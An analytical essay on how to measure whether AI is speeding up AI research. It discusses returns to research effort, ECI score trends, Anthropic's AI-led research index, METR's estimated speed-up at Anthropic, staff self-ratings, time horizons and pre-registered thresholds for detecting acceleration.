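Some of the most useful figures are missing. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues propose that outsiders estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, and that companies report more sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

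### A healthy trend with a falling return

Suppose algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, but research effort starts to grow sixfold a year instead of threefold. Efficiency still follows the same straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the return to research has fallen from 1 (ln 3/ln 3) to 0.61 (ln 3/ln 6). The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration has risen from about 15 per cent per ECI point to 25 per cent.

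A jump like this is easy to miss because it can come from a small part of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by spending. Suppose staff and experimental compute take four fifths of the budget and triple, while running AI models takes one fifth and grows 100-fold. The average is 0.8 × ln 3 + 0.2 × ln 100, or about 1.8, which means research effort grows about sixfold.

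The return can also appear to fall when the true return hasn't changed, because extra effort takes time to raise efficiency. In the Jones equation with λ and β both at 0.5, the true return is always 1. The table shows what happens if effort has been tripling every year and then starts to grow sixfold every year.

| Year after the change | Growth in efficiency | Return calculated from that year |
|---|---|---|
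| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4.6-fold | 0.86 |
| 3 | 5.3-fold | 0.94 |

A reading of 0.7 in the first year is therefore weak evidence that ideas have become harder to find. Readings of 0.7 for three years would be much stronger evidence.

The result also depends on whether growth is measured in dollars or in compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow 1.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. If chip performance per dollar improved by 49 per cent, the 2025 spending would have bought about 2.7 times as much compute as in 2024.

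Even the choice of unit for compute can change the result. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives the two growth rates mentioned earlier, 2.6-fold for raw computing power and 4.6-fold for capacity to run agents. If a laboratory's resources grew at these rates while its algorithms tripled in efficiency, its return would be 1.15 by the first measure, above the threshold, and 0.72 by the second, below it.

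Capacity to run agents is the better measure of AI labour, but it is calculated rather than measured directly. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved only about half its calculated throughput in a test with one model. An error like that distorts the growth rate only if its relative size differs between old and new chips.

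### Sixteen points a year

The highest ECI score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimates of 14 to 15 for the longer trend. The increase rules out a plateau on this index during that period, but it isn't clear evidence of acceleration. If each score has a typical error of two points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of 2.8, which is more than enough to explain the gap between the recent rate and the longer trend.

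A newer result makes acceleration more plausible. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which Epoch AI describes as above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. The frontier has risen 24 points in the roughly 15 months since GPT-5, or 19 a year, and seven points in the roughly two months since Astra, or about 40 a year. The difference between these rates shows that a slope between two neighbouring records means little.

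With the same errors, distinguishing 20 points a year from 15 with reasonable confidence would take about 14 months of data. All the scores should also come from the same edition of the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, so old and new scores may not be strictly comparable.

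At 4.5 ECI points per doubling of training compute, a steady gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute about tenfold every year. The ECI is in effect a logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess, so a constant yearly gain in points is not linear progress in the ordinary sense. For the same reason, a fall in percentage growth from 10 per cent (150 to 165) to 9 per cent (165 to 180) does not indicate a slowdown.

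### Scores with a maximum and horizons without one

Anthropic's index of AI-led research is a percentage, so it will have to level off as it approaches 100. If the share was 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, the odds that AI led a given piece of work rose about 35-fold. As an illustration, if the odds kept rising 35-fold every six months, the share would reach 92 per cent in February 2027 and 99.8 per cent in August 2027. The half-yearly gain would go from 25 percentage points to 66 and then to 7. That drop would look like a sudden stall, even though the odds were still growing at the same rate.

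Time horizons can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. The time horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success on the 16-hour tasks.

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Odds | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 64 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 304 hours |
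| 99% | 99 | 1,584 hours |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

When a model's score rises from 95 to 99 per cent, its estimated horizon grows more than fivefold, to about nine months of full-time work, even though nobody has tested a task longer than two working days. At 100 per cent the horizon is infinite, but this only means that the model has mastered one narrow set of tasks. METR warns about estimates above 16 hours because of the same problem.

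OpenAI has proposed another measure, log-perplexity, which is essentially the pretraining loss that the Chinchilla law predicts. It flattens too, because each tenfold increase in compute, with data growing in step, removes only about a third of the gap between the loss and its floor.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi supports publishing the figure but objects that it covers only pretraining and varies with how a model divides text into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. A laboratory's score could therefore stay flat while its models improved enormously. Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is an artefact of how the company measured it.

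### How much faster is Anthropic?

Anthropic has described its own speed in ways that seem to conflict but can all be true. Its index of AI-led research, which measures who does the work, rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in half a year. It had also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in the pace of progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called progress "drastically faster", a phrase that doesn't specify how much faster.

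The index uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

By Amdahl's law, even if the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But if AI helps with 90 per cent of the work, making that part 2.1 times as fast is enough to make research as a whole 1.9 times as fast. The share that AI leads could therefore be a poor guide to the speed-up, at least while most of the gain comes from people working with AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to what staff told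 METR, most of the company's research still advances this way.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and, in findings published on 5 November, estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the main estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

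The baseline may also be too low. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 25 per cent higher than the one METR used, the estimated speed-up would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. Based on the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would then have sped up progress by a factor of around 1.7.

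It is unclear whether Anthropic has passed a twofold test, because the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

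thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* traces a quick rise in Anthropic's estimates, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, before METR arrived at 1.9. The rise to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models, so these numbers don't form a consistent series. Anyone who mixes released and unreleased models also has to date them in the same way. If models came out three months after training ended, dating old ones by release and new ones by the end of training would make a year's progress appear to take nine months, which is 33 per cent faster.

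### When laboratories rate themselves

Staff estimates of their own productivity are far higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

OpenAI asked researchers a better question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If labour makes up a third of research effort and compute two thirds, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, losing 40 per cent of the staff would cut research effort by 16 per cent, and losing 30 per cent of the compute would cut it by 21 per cent. Agents worth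 about that much would raise research effort by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. These answers are still opinions, but people probably answer more carefully when they have to say what they would give up.

A success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if the mix of tasks changes. OpenAI's agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve its models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of each, the average would be 52 per cent. If researchers learned to hand over four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68 per cent. To be useful, an intervention rate must therefore be measured on a fixed mix of tasks.

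Outside reviewers can correct some of these problems, but only if readers can check their evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge METR's conclusion that no major bottleneck is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, a conclusion METR itself is not confident in.

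In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor these metrics. The evaluators would help most if they could publish the same metrics at regular intervals, whatever the results.

### A higher level or a faster rate

A burst of faster progress can leave AI at a higher level without permanently raising the rate at which it improves. While the burst lasts, it is easy to mistake for a permanent speedup. Suppose capability doubles every 12 months, and new tools add one extra doubling spread over half a year. During those six months, capability doubles every four months, three times as fast as before. Afterwards it returns to doubling every 12 months, though the models stay a year ahead of the old path. A test for lasting acceleration therefore has to cover a longer period than the burst.

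Naam argues that AI performs far worse on real research tasks than benchmark forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. How well OpenAI's figures support him depends on how reliable the agents have to be. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve through the two groups of tasks gives a rough time horizon for real research work.

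| Success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50 per cent reliability, the agents improved nearly as fast as models do on METR's tasks, but at 80 per cent, the level Naam uses, they barely improved. Their odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

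The 80 per cent row is much less reliable, because it extends the curve to tasks of about 15 minutes, while the shortest tasks in the data take two hours. Naam's comparison covers a different period, June to October, so this calculation doesn't test it directly. But the calculation does show that a claim about the growth of time horizons means little unless it states the success rate.

Naam's broader point is sound, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and both horizons in the table are far shorter than the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. However, short horizons on real work don't show that those horizons are growing slowly. Naam also says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so his conclusion may not hold for Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

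### Thresholds before data

A forecaster who decides what counts as a slowdown only after seeing the results can nearly always find one. The first step is therefore to write down the indicator, period and threshold in advance. For example, the forecaster might accept a twofold acceleration only if the whole 95 per cent interval lies above 2 in two successive half-years, and a slowdown only if it lies below 1. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 meets neither test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its metrics would trigger limits on automation.

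Next, the forecaster fits several curves to the logarithm of the quantity, as METR does with time horizons. (ECI scores can be fitted directly.) The curves should include a straight line, a line that bends once and a logistic curve. The bent line will always fit past data at least as well as the straight one, because setting its bend to zero gives a straight line, so a better fit to past data is not enough reason to choose the bent line.

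Holding out the newest models gives a fairer test. A line that starts at GPT-5's score of 150 and rises by 14.5 points a year predicts about 168 for November 2026, six points below Fable 5.2's score. One model could be an outlier, so the forecaster should repeat the test with many cut-off dates.

The same method can help distinguish a one-off jump from faster growth. If Fable 5.2 reflects a one-off jump and growth continues at 14.5 points a year, the record should be near 188 in November 2027. If the record keeps rising at 19 points a year, it should be near 193. These forecasts differ by only five points, so it may take more than a year to tell which is right.

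Finally, the forecaster adjusts output for inputs. Fifteen ECI points a year correspond to roughly tenfold growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. If training compute grows fivefold, algorithms account for the remaining factor of two. Suppose chip shortages then cut the growth of training compute to 2.6-fold, but the ECI still rises by 15 points. Algorithms must now be improving 3.9-fold a year, a sharp acceleration that the ECI trend alone would not show. To find out whether a stronger feedback loop or just more research effort caused it, the forecaster compares the acceleration with the growth of research effort over the same years, allowing for the delay before new effort produces results.
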